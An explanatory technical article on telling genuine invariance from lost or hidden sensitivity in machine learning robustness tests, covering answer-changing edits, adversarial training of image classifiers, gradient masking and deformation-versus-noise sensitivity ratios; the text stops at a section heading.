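# Telling real invariance from lost sensitivity in robustness tests

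## How a model that ignores its input passes a robustness test

A robust machine learning model gives the same output when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A spam filter should classify a message the same way if a typo is added, and a program that reads handwritten digits should still read a 7 when the digit is shifted slightly to the left. Researchers usually test robustness by running the model before and after a controlled change to the input and counting how often the output stays the same. A model that has stopped responding to its input also scores well on this test. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned what to disregard or now disregards too much.

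### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

An *edit* is a controlled change to an input (many papers call it a perturbation). An *answer-preserving edit* leaves the correct output unchanged, while an *answer-changing edit* alters it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses simple answer-preserving edits in 677 pairs of school mathematics problems, where the problems in each pair differ only in the characters' names or in how a number is written, such as "60%" and "60 percent". An answer-changing edit can be just as small. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) change "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee", so a serving robot should no longer bring coffee.

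Moving a handwritten digit slightly to one side preserves the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5 by altering 20 pixels. Moving the whole digit can alter more pixels than that, so the number of pixels altered is a poor guide to whether an edit changes the correct answer.

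The correct output has to come from outside the model. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues write $o(x)$ for the label that an oracle, such as a human judge, gives to input $x$. An edit from $x$ to $x'$ preserves the answer if $o(x') = o(x)$ and changes it otherwise. Even a typo needs checking, because it can destroy a word that the question depends on. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how language models cope with reworded or damaged prompts, accepts an edit as meaning-preserving only if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it disappears. Three expert annotators checked samples of the riskier edits by hand.

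An *edit family* is a group of edits of one kind, such as typos, negations or number swaps. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses seven families, each at five levels of severity. A model's *response* to an edit is how much, or how often, its output or its internal code changes. Invariance is always the absence of a response to a particular kind of change. Jacobsen and colleagues found image networks that were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones.

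### The constant function

The invariance score is the share of answer-preserving pairs $(x, x')$ for which $f(x') = f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$. A model that returns the same output $c$ for every input scores 100% on any task and with any edits, because $f(x') = c = f(x)$ on every pair.

Graded measures have the same problem. A constant function gets the best possible value on any measure that depends only on the distance between the outputs before and after an edit and is best when that distance is zero. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) study methods that explain a prediction by scoring each input feature's contribution. Their reliability index is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. A method that returned identical scores for every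 input would have $\Delta = 0$ under small input noise and so an index of 1, the maximum. Sengupta and colleagues offer the index as a complement to checks of correctness, and this example shows why those checks are needed.

A robustness measure that takes correctness into account can still pass a constant model, one that gives the same answer to every problem. *Fragile Reasoning* counts a "flip" when a model solves the original problem and fails the edited one. Both versions have the same correct answer, so a flip requires the output to change, and a constant model never flips. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (2026) avoids this problem by computing two numbers for problems posed in three equivalent forms. Consistency is the share of problems on which the model gives the same answer to all three forms. Invariance, as the paper defines it, also requires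 those answers to be correct. The difference between the two numbers is the share of problems on which the model gave the same wrong answer three times. A constant model would score 100% on consistency, but its invariance score would be only the share of problems for which its one answer happens to be correct.

### Why accuracy does not close the gap

The natural fix is to report accuracy on unedited inputs next to the invariance score. This rules out a model that gives the same output for every input, but not one that reads most of its input properly and ignores one kind of edit.

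In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) explain how a network that labels the links in a graph (a set of points joined by lines) could pass a robustness test by ignoring part of its input. Suppose the network labels unedited graphs accurately but ignores any extra piece that someone attaches. It passes the accuracy test because unedited graphs have no extra pieces, and it passes the robustness test because its labels never change when an attached piece leaves the correct answer the same. When an attached piece does change the correct answer, the network still gives the old one, which is now wrong. More generally, ignoring a feature lowers accuracy only on test inputs where that feature decides the answer, and an ordinary test set may contain very few of them.

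Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one, along a suitable path, without changing the network's prediction.

This also happens in ordinary language tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had been further trained to judge whether two questions from the site Quora ask the same thing. The models were almost equally accurate, BERT at 91.1% and RoBERTa at 91.3%. But on simple question pairs that differ only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, BERT failed 98.0% of the time and RoBERTa 34.4%.

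In a more extreme case from Niu and Bansal, two copies of a dialogue system called DynoNet each held a private list and had to find the one entry that both lists shared. They succeeded in 94% of conversations. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word with a random one, except the names of people, schools and other entities, the copies succeeded in 95%. The other words contributed nothing to the result, which could not be seen from the original success rate alone.

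### Why training permits it

Many methods for making a model robust add an invariance penalty to the usual training loss. In outline, training minimises

$$\text{average } \ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{average } d(f(x), f(x')),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error against the correct label $y$, $d$ measures how far the output moves after an answer-preserving edit, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A predictor that ignores the edited part of the input has a penalty of exactly zero. So has a predictor that tells harmless edits of that kind from consequential ones. The accuracy term separates the two predictors only if the training data contain answer-changing edits of the same kind; without such edits, both predictors can reach the same total loss. Dong and Qin note the limiting case from earlier work on invariance penalties: a representation that discards everything satisfies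 the penalty trivially, and only the accuracy term rules it out.

What breaks the tie? Simplicity may. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) compares predictors by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. Let $G$ be the part of the input that a restricted class of predictors cannot see, $Z$ the rest, and $Y$ the outcome. Over $n$ examples the restricted class costs

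$$[\,L(\text{restricted}) - L(\text{full})\,] + n \cdot I(Y; G \mid Z)$$

more bits than the full one. The bracket compares the lengths of the models and is negative when ignoring $G$ makes the model simpler. The term $I(Y; G \mid Z)$ is the price per example of not seeing $G$. The paper applies the formula to different notations for a robot's commands, but it carries over. If nothing in the training data makes $G$ useful for predicting the answer, the price is zero, ignoring $G$ wins whenever it saves any bits at all, and a larger dataset of the same sort changes nothing. Once answer-changing edits appear, the price is positive and grows with $n$. Neural network training does not literally minimise description length, so the formula indicates the direction of the pressure and not its strength.

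Training can make a network excessively invariant even without a penalty that encourages this. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If a few features already predict the label, cross-entropy gives the network no incentive to use the other features that bear on the class.

Niu and Bansal tried the remedy that this account suggests. They trained VHRED, a model that answers technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system, on pairs of normal and negated inputs, with a loss that penalises the model if the old reply stays nearly as probable after the negation. Their score measures how well the technical verbs in a reply match those in the reference reply to the original input, so a lower score is better on negated inputs. That score fell from 6.06 to 5.01, while the score on normal inputs did not change by a statistically significant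 amount (5.94 to 6.07). These scores are out of 100, so the model is weak, but it became more responsive to negation without doing worse on normal inputs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests a model on 100 answer-preserving and 100 answer-changing pairs, all built from inputs that the model answers correctly before the edit. It then retrains the model in two ways, giving models B and C, and adds a constant model for comparison. (The constant model would get most of the unedited inputs wrong; its row only shows what the counts do at the extreme.)

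| Model | Keeps its answer on answer-preserving pairs | Changes to the new correct answer on answer-changing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Retrained model B | 97 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Retrained model C | 97 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Constant model | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A team that measured only how often each model kept its answer would see the same 12-point gain for B and C and rank the constant model above both. On the answer-changing pairs, B's rate of correct responses fell by 30 points, while C's did not fall.

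Whether B is worse than the starting model depends on how it is used. If all errors are equally bad, B makes fewer of them as long as less than about 29% of the edits it receives change the answer. At that share, its loss of 30 on those edits cancels its gain of 12 on the rest. A team might knowingly accept that trade, but it could not detect the trade from the invariance score alone.

Suppose also that the answer-changing pairs are 50 negations and 50 number swaps, and that the starting model gets 45 of each right. B's total of 60 could be 30 negations and 30 number swaps, which would mean it lost sensitivity to both equally. It could also be 45 negations and 15 number swaps, in which case a test made only of negations would show no loss.

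### What a rising score can mean

C shows *genuine invariance*, meaning that it no longer responds, or barely responds, to answer-preserving edits but still responds to answer-changing ones. B shows *suppressed sensitivity*, a weaker response to answer-changing edits, which may affect all of them or only one family. Suppression within one family is harder to find because the tester has to try the right family. Dong and Qin address this with a matched control, an answer-changing edit of the same form as the edits that the model learned to ignore. Raw changes also mislead if the whole scale of a model's outputs or internal code shrinks, so some researchers divide the response to one kind of edit by the response to generic edits of equal size, or by the change in the signal that feeds the code.

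A robustness score can also rise while the model still responds in unwanted ways to edits that the test doesn't cover. This is *hidden sensitivity*. In Ribeiro and colleagues' results from late 2019, swapping two neighbouring characters changed the prediction of Amazon's commercial sentiment analyser on 10.4% of tweets about airlines, while adding a random web address or user name changed it on 24.8%. If Amazon had trained away the typo failures and tested only on typos, the larger fault could have remained.

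Suppressed and hidden sensitivity are faults that need different tests, and a model can have both. Answer-changing edits expose suppressed sensitivity but not hidden sensitivity, which shows up only under further answer-preserving edits from other families, at greater severity, or on larger inputs.

### The first tests in both directions

Language researchers were testing both directions by 2018. Niu and Bansal divided their edits into Should-Not-Change and Should-Change strategies, and found that negations and antonyms ("install" to "uninstall") made no significant difference to the scores of two Ubuntu dialogue models. Ribeiro and colleagues developed the idea into a general method, CheckList, which combines invariance tests, directional tests, where the output should move a certain way, and simple labelled examples for each skill. A Microsoft team that used it for about five hours on its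 own heavily tested sentiment product found many previously unknown bugs. In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small, mostly answer-changing edits to test items from ten datasets for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They counted a model as consistent on an item only if it got the original and all its edited versions right. Scores fell on all ten datasets, by as much as 25.7 points, while people tested on four of them lost at most 6.8.

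For one of the contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, which had scored 95.7% on a standard test. They changed phrases so that they attached to a different word. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for example, the last phrase belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in 17.3% of 150 cases. This is partly because these attachments were difficult, since it scored only 64.7% on them before any edit and 46.0% after. But if its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would have got both right about 30% of the time. The shortfall fits Gardner and colleagues' interpretation that the parser tends to choose one attachment for a given group of words and rarely changes it in response to the rest of the phrase.

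Not every two-directional test catches a constant model. In one of CheckList's directional tests, the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, and the model fails only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1, so a model whose score never changes passes. To catch that model, the test has to require a change in output, as contrast sets do. Even then, Gardner and colleagues stress that a good result cannot confirm that the model's decision boundary around an input is correct, because nobody can write out every relevant edit. In all three projects, people or rules of thumb decided whether an edit changed the correct answer, and a wrong decision can make a model look insensitive when it was right to keep its answer.

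## Image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

Researchers who test image classifiers usually assume that a small enough edit preserves the correct label, and they seldom ask people to check. Most work on *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail, rests on this assumption. Alterations too faint for a person to notice can ruin a network's performance. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0% under attack.

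### Adversarial training and the norm ball

The *norm ball* of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $x$ is the set of all images $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the edit $\delta$. Different norms measure size differently. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of pixels changed, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 30% of the full range.

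*Adversarial training* fits a network $f$ to the worst images that a search can find in these balls:

$$\min_{f}\; \text{average} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

The training program approximates the inner maximum by computing the gradient, the direction in pixel space that raises the loss $\ell$ fastest. It moves the image a small step in that direction, brings it back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. It then adjusts the network to give the resulting image the original label $y$. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which the network gives the correct label everywhere in the ball.

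The label $y$ in the formula doesn't depend on $\delta$, so if the ball contains an image that people would label differently, training pushes the network to misclassify it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that if the measure of an edit's size is badly chosen, no radius rules out both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. In one of their examples, an edit of $\ell_2$ size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest edit that turns $x$ into an image of another class, and suppose that some harmless edit is larger. If the radius is $\varepsilon^*(x)$ or less, the harmless edit lies outside the ball, and the network may still be too sensitive to it. If the radius is larger, a network that keeps the same label throughout the ball is too invariant, because it gives the old label to an image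 whose class has changed.

### Where the idea of excessive invariance came from

Jacobsen and colleagues first showed how far excessive invariance can go without limiting changes to a small distance from the original image. They built a classifier that turns an image into a code with as many numbers as the image has, and can recover the image exactly from that code. Its decision depends on only a few of those numbers, 10 for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

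Jacobsen and colleagues combined the numbers a network used to classify one image with the numbers it left unused for another, then ran the network backwards to produce a picture. The picture looked like the second image but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network performed about as well as VGG19, a common network of the time, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

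The unused numbers still held information about the class, and a second classifier trained on them alone did better than the original. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a training term that penalises the network when such a second classifier succeeds. They trained networks on digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the class, then tested them without that pixel. The error rate was 57.09% after ordinary training and 34.73% with the new term, which helped the network use the shape of the digit.

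Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained for norm robustness were more vulnerable than undefended ones to edits within the norm ball that change an image's true label but not the classifier's prediction. Tramèr and colleagues then tested this in detail.

### Changing a digit without leaving the ball

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which existing methods gave strong robustness to norm-bounded edits.

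To turn an 8 into another digit by changing few pixels, their program took training images of other digits and shifted, rotated, sheared and resized them slightly. It picked the one closest to the 8 and grouped the pixels where the two differed into clusters. It then tried copying different combinations of clusters into the 8. A generative model, trained to score how plausible an image of a given digit is, helped choose among the results. The successful edits changed 25.9 pixels on average. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the program blended the original towards an image of another digit as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also made edits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

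Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label that differed from the original. By this standard, 55 of the 100 pixel-count edits succeeded, as did 21 of 100 automatic edits at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3 and 37 of 100 at radius 0.4. The handmade edits at radius 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time. The judges hardly ever disagreed on unmodified digits, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the changed labels.

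Tramèr and colleagues then ran six models on the edits that had changed people's labels. The table shows how often the models agreed with the new human labels and how they scored on the usual test, where the correct answer is always the original label. ABS, Binary-ABS and $\ell_0$-Sparse are defences from earlier research.

| Model | Usual test, up to 25 pixels changed | Agreement with people, pixel-count edits | Usual test, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.4 | Agreement with people, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.4 |
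|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ radius 2 | 40% | 27% | 0% | 19% |
| $\ell_0$-Sparse | 45% | 38% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 60% | 8% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one. At radius 0.4, Binary-ABS was by far the best on the usual test and the worst on the label-changing edits. Instability alone can't explain the undefended model's 80% agreement, because a model had to give the new digit that people saw, and a random change of answer would seldom match it.

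The ranking is not strict, since Binary-ABS did better than the $\ell_2$-trained network in both pixel-count columns. The models also differ in design, several were not built to resist these edits, and the percentages are based on only a few dozen images. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design with different radii, which allows a cleaner comparison. As the $\ell_\infty$ training radius rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often on the label-changing edits. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. A similar series trained with the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, showed the same trend on the pixel-count edits.

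One network has a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that its answer stays correct for 87% of test images under any edit within $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.4. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct for every such edit, even when people would now label the image differently. On all 100 automatic edits at that radius, successful or not, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade edits, it agreed with them 12% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

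All this depends on human judges, which makes the test slow and expensive. Dong and Qin's certified answer-changing edits to graphs need none.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not suffer

How can a network ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still classify ordinary digits well? Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small invented task. A hidden value $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1 = z/2$, determines the correct label by its sign. A second feature, $x_2$, equals $z$ with probability $\tfrac12(1+1/k)$ and $-z$ otherwise. (Further weak features matter only for excessive sensitivity.)

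Outside the released dataset, $k$ is large and $x_2$ barely predicts the label, matching it 50.5% of the time at $k=100$. But people tidy datasets before they release them, and tidying can strengthen accidental correlations. Suppose that $k=1.02$ in the released data, so that $x_2$ matches the label about 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ then has a robust accuracy of about 99% on the dataset under $\ell_\infty$ edits of size 0.99, because reversing the sign of $x_2$ takes a change of at least 1. But an edit slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of $x_1$, and with it the correct label, so under the worst edits of size 0.99 the classifier never agrees with the true labels.

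Tramèr and colleagues call $x_2$ an *overly robust feature*. They suggest that the number of bright pixels is a similar feature in MNIST. It is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.4, but it probably doesn't help much in identifying 8s outside the dataset.

If developers know that a feature is irrelevant to the label, they can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this by slightly rotating and shifting images of digits before searching for the worst perturbation within the allowed radius. This made high robustness at large radii harder to reach, and the networks agreed with people more often on edits that changed the correct label. Networks trained with large radii still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

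### Does a better set of edits remove the conflict?

The argument for a forced trade-off applies to a ball that mixes harmless and label-changing edits. One reply is to choose a different set. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure an edit by how far it goes towards another class. They call a direction $u$ unsafe at $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the correct label, and define the threat of an edit as

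$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u \text{ unsafe}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Here $\langle \delta, u\rangle$ is how far the edit moves along $u$, and $g(x,u)$ is how far one can move along $u$ before the label changes. An edit that reaches an image of another class has crossed the boundary in its own direction, so its threat is above 1. Edits with a threat of at most 1 therefore never change the label. A perfect classifier gives the same label for all of them, so requiring robustness to these edits no longer conflicts with requiring correct answers.

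This removes the forced conflict, but using the formula requires knowing where the true label changes, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. Tramèr and colleagues had already proved a related limit. If a distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one could classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

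Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from 50 representative training images of each other class, and assume that an image keeps its label for half the distance to each one. On ImageNet, they compared 150 harmless corruptions, such as blur and noise at different strengths, with edits that turn a photograph of one class into a photograph of another. Any $\ell_\infty$ limit strict enough to exclude the class-changing edits also excluded many harmless ones, while their measure separated most of the harmless edits from the class-changing ones. This is encouraging, but replacing an entire photograph is easier to recognise as a change of class than redrawing 20 pixels of a digit. The set of allowed edits can also exclude harmless edits that point towards another class, so a network can pass the test and still be too sensitive to those.

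### Evidence from photographs

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict in photographs once networks became robust enough to show it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found signs of it in the standard benchmark for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual $\ell_\infty$ radius for this benchmark is 8/255. Their best network, which set a record at the time, correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified.

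The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, about 280 images, the network chose the same new class as most of the people, but the benchmark counted its answer as an error. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. A network with a perfect score on the original benchmark would have to give the old label to all 727, which would be excessive invariance wherever people now see a different class.

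Three labellers from the research team are too few to estimate the number precisely, but the direction of the bias is clear. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) states formally, for a simple class of models, that the standard robust error is an upper bound on a classifier's vulnerability to edits that preserve the true label, because it also counts cases where an edit changes the true label and the classifier doesn't keep the old one.

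Other recent work suggests that robust training can also reduce excess invariance. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, whose input images have 3,072 pixel values, one estimate was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and so less excess invariance by this measure, though even the most robust networks remained far from human perception. However, the images come from a search that starts from random noise, and many of them look like noise and have no correct label. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such images from their definition and count only edits that produce another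 recognisable class. Robust networks also reach the 90% threshold less easily, because their confidence on ordinary test images is typically 60% to 70%, and this may explain part of the difference in dimension.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, studied which changes a network tolerates. They started with an image that strongly activated the output unit for a category, such as "cup". They then searched for images that still activated the unit but differed as much as possible from the original at a chosen stage of processing. Twenty-five people and several other networks tried to assign the resulting images to one of 12 categories. When the search maximised differences in pixels, images from an adversarially trained (robust) network were easier to recognise than those from a standard network. When it maximised differences in deep layers, images from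 the robust network became much harder to recognise and those from the standard network became easier, so the robust network's advantage shrank. The new images only approximately preserved the unit's activation (in the pixel-level search, the robust network's units lost 34% on average), but the result suggests that a network can tolerate sensible changes at one level of processing and changes that make an image unrecognisable at another.

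### When the search misses the sensitivity

Except for the certified result, the robust accuracies above depend on searches failing to find a damaging edit. Salvatore and colleagues note that such a score is only an upper bound, since a stronger search might succeed. A defence can also raise the score by making the search less effective. For example, it might round every pixel to one of a few grey levels before classification. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. The network may still change its answer when an edit pushes enough pixels past a jump. This is called *gradient masking*, and it is a case of hidden sensitivity.

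In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obscured gradients. Using searches adapted to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Their work helped make it normal to test a defence against searches designed for it.

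Several checks can reveal masking. Testers can compare the gradient search with methods that don't use the network's gradients, such as random edits or edits found on a different network. If these weaker methods find more failures, the gradient search isn't working. Testers can also enlarge the ball. At $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.5, an edit can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the network gives that grey image a single label. True robust accuracy can be no higher than the share of test images with that label, which is about one in ten for digits. A higher score proves that the search has missed edits that cause failures.

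A certificate rules out hidden sensitivity inside the ball for the images it covers, because the proof applies to every edit there. It does not rule out suppressed sensitivity, as the certified digit classifier showed.

A network can also be sensitive to perturbations just larger than those tested, even when nothing is wrong with its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3 that scored 92% on the usual test at that radius, 7% at radius 0.4, and 0% when the attack could change up to 25 pixels by any amount. Excessive invariance can also extend beyond the training radius. A network trained at radius 0.2 scored only 6% on the usual test at radius 0.3, yet it was more likely than an undefended network to keep its original answer when edits of that size changed the correct label.

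## Comparing a network's response to image deformations with its response to noise

Robust accuracy measures only whether an edit changes the label. A finer measure is how much the edit changes the network's output or internal activations, with a smaller change counting as greater invariance. But the size of that change depends on scale. For example, halving every output of a classifier halves its response to every edit without changing any label.

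The usual remedy is to divide the network's response to a deformation by a second response of the same network, such as its response to noise or the difference between its outputs for two unrelated images. Dividing instead by the size of the change that entered the part being measured gives an input-normalised gain. The meaning of the result depends on the choice of divisor.

### Smooth deformations and noise of the same size

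Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compare two kinds of edit. A *smooth deformation* shifts each point of an image by a small amount that varies gradually across the picture, as if the image were on a rubber sheet that someone stretched slightly. If $\tau(s)$ is the shift at point $s$, the deformed image is

$$[\tau x](s) = x(s - \tau(s)).$$

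The horizontal part of the shift is a random sum of waves,

$$\tau_u(u,v) = \sum_{i^2+j^2\le c^2} C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u)\,\sin(j\pi v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 1 across and down the picture. The vertical part has the same form. The waves are zero at the edges, so the frame stays in place. Each $C_{ij}$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $T/(i^2+j^2)$, where $T$ sets the strength of the deformation and $c$ excludes the most rapid waves. If $T$ is too large, the picture tears into pieces. If it is too small, the pixels move by much less than their own width, and the result depends on how the program fills in values between pixels. Petrini and colleagues therefore use a typical shift of one pixel in their main comparisons.

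The other edit adds random noise $\eta$ to the pixels. Its size equals the average distance $\|\tau x - x\|$ between an image and its deformed version, so the two edits alter the pixel values by the same amount on average. The two normalised responses are

$$D = \frac{\langle \|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle \|f(x)-f(z)\|^2\rangle}, \qquad G = \frac{\langle \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle \|f(x)-f(z)\|^2\rangle},$$

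where $x$ and $z$ are different test images and the angle brackets stand for an average (the main results use medians). The *relative sensitivity* to deformations is $R = D/G$. Petrini and colleagues call it relative stability, but a lower value means a more stable network.

Shrinking all the outputs leaves $D$ and $G$ unchanged, because the distance between the outputs for $x$ and $z$ shrinks as well. Some networks are also more sensitive than others to small edits of any kind, so $R = D/G$ compares the response to deformations with that general sensitivity.

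The invented numbers below show what each measure can separate. The first three columns of figures are average squared distances between outputs.

| Network | After deformation | After noise | Between two images | $D$ | $G$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All outputs smaller | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Less responsive to both edits | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
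| Less responsive to deformation only | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| More responsive to noise only | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The raw response to deformation halves in three of the four altered networks, but only one of those has learned anything specific to deformations. $R$ stays at 0.5 when both responses halve and falls to 0.25 when only the deformation response does. But $R$ also falls to 0.25 in the remaining network, whose response to deformation hasn't changed.

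A constant network no longer gets a perfect score, since its ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### How the ratio relates to test error

Petrini and colleagues trained 15 network designs on CIFAR-10. The designs ranged from fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit reads every pixel, to EfficientNets, which were among the most accurate image classifiers of the time. The researchers trained five copies of each design from different random starting points and measured each copy's responses on 500 test images.

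Before training, $R$ was close to 1, so the networks responded to deformations about as much as to noise. After training, $R$ was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for two modern designs on four datasets, but it rose above 1 for the fully connected network. For LeNet, an early convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, $R$ fell to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023), a thesis that includes this line of work, also reports that fully connected networks become less invariant to deformations during training. They can learn to ignore a fixed direction in the input, but can do badly at learning to ignore smooth deformations.

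Across the 15 designs on CIFAR-10, the test error roughly followed

$$\text{test error} \approx 0.2\sqrt{R}.$$

By this formula, a network with $R = 0.01$ misclassifies about 2% of test images, and dividing $R$ by four corresponds to halving the error. The table lists the correlation between test error and each measure. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST pictures of clothes, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

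| Dataset | Deformation response $D$ | Noise response $G$ | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |

The ratio is clearly the best predictor on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. On MNIST and Tiny ImageNet it is only slightly better than the deformation response alone, and on SVHN it is worse. So the case for dividing by the noise response is weaker than the CIFAR-10 correlation of 0.97 suggests. That correlation may also be high partly because the networks compared vary widely in design and include fully connected ones with high errors. On Tiny ImageNet, where Petrini and colleagues could not train the simplest designs, the correlation was 0.74.

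The noise column is more surprising, because on every dataset the networks that responded more to noise tended to make fewer errors. Petrini and colleagues explain this with a simple task in which a point's class depends only on its horizontal position. Suppose two training points of opposite classes lie just either side of the boundary but far apart vertically. A network that ignores vertical position has to change its output sharply across the small horizontal gap, while one that uses vertical position can change its output gradually over the larger distance between the points. The network that ignores vertical position has learned the correct rule, and its output is also steeper near the boundary, so it responds more when noise pushes a point horizontally.

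In this task $R$ falls as $1/P$, where $P$ is the number of training examples, because the network's weights on the irrelevant directions shrink as $1/\sqrt{P}$ and the response is squared. On real images, $R$ was consistent with this rate over part of the range for the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, but fell more slowly for the EfficientNets.

None of this proves that a lower $R$ causes better classification, since the 15 designs differ in many other ways. One EfficientNet had a lower $R$ and a lower error when first trained on ImageNet, but the extra training could have improved the two separately. The effect does not depend on *data augmentation*, which is training with altered copies of the images. ResNets had broadly similar values of $R$ whether they were trained without augmentation, with shifted images or with deformed images, though the deformed images reduced it somewhat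 further.

### Two measures for single units

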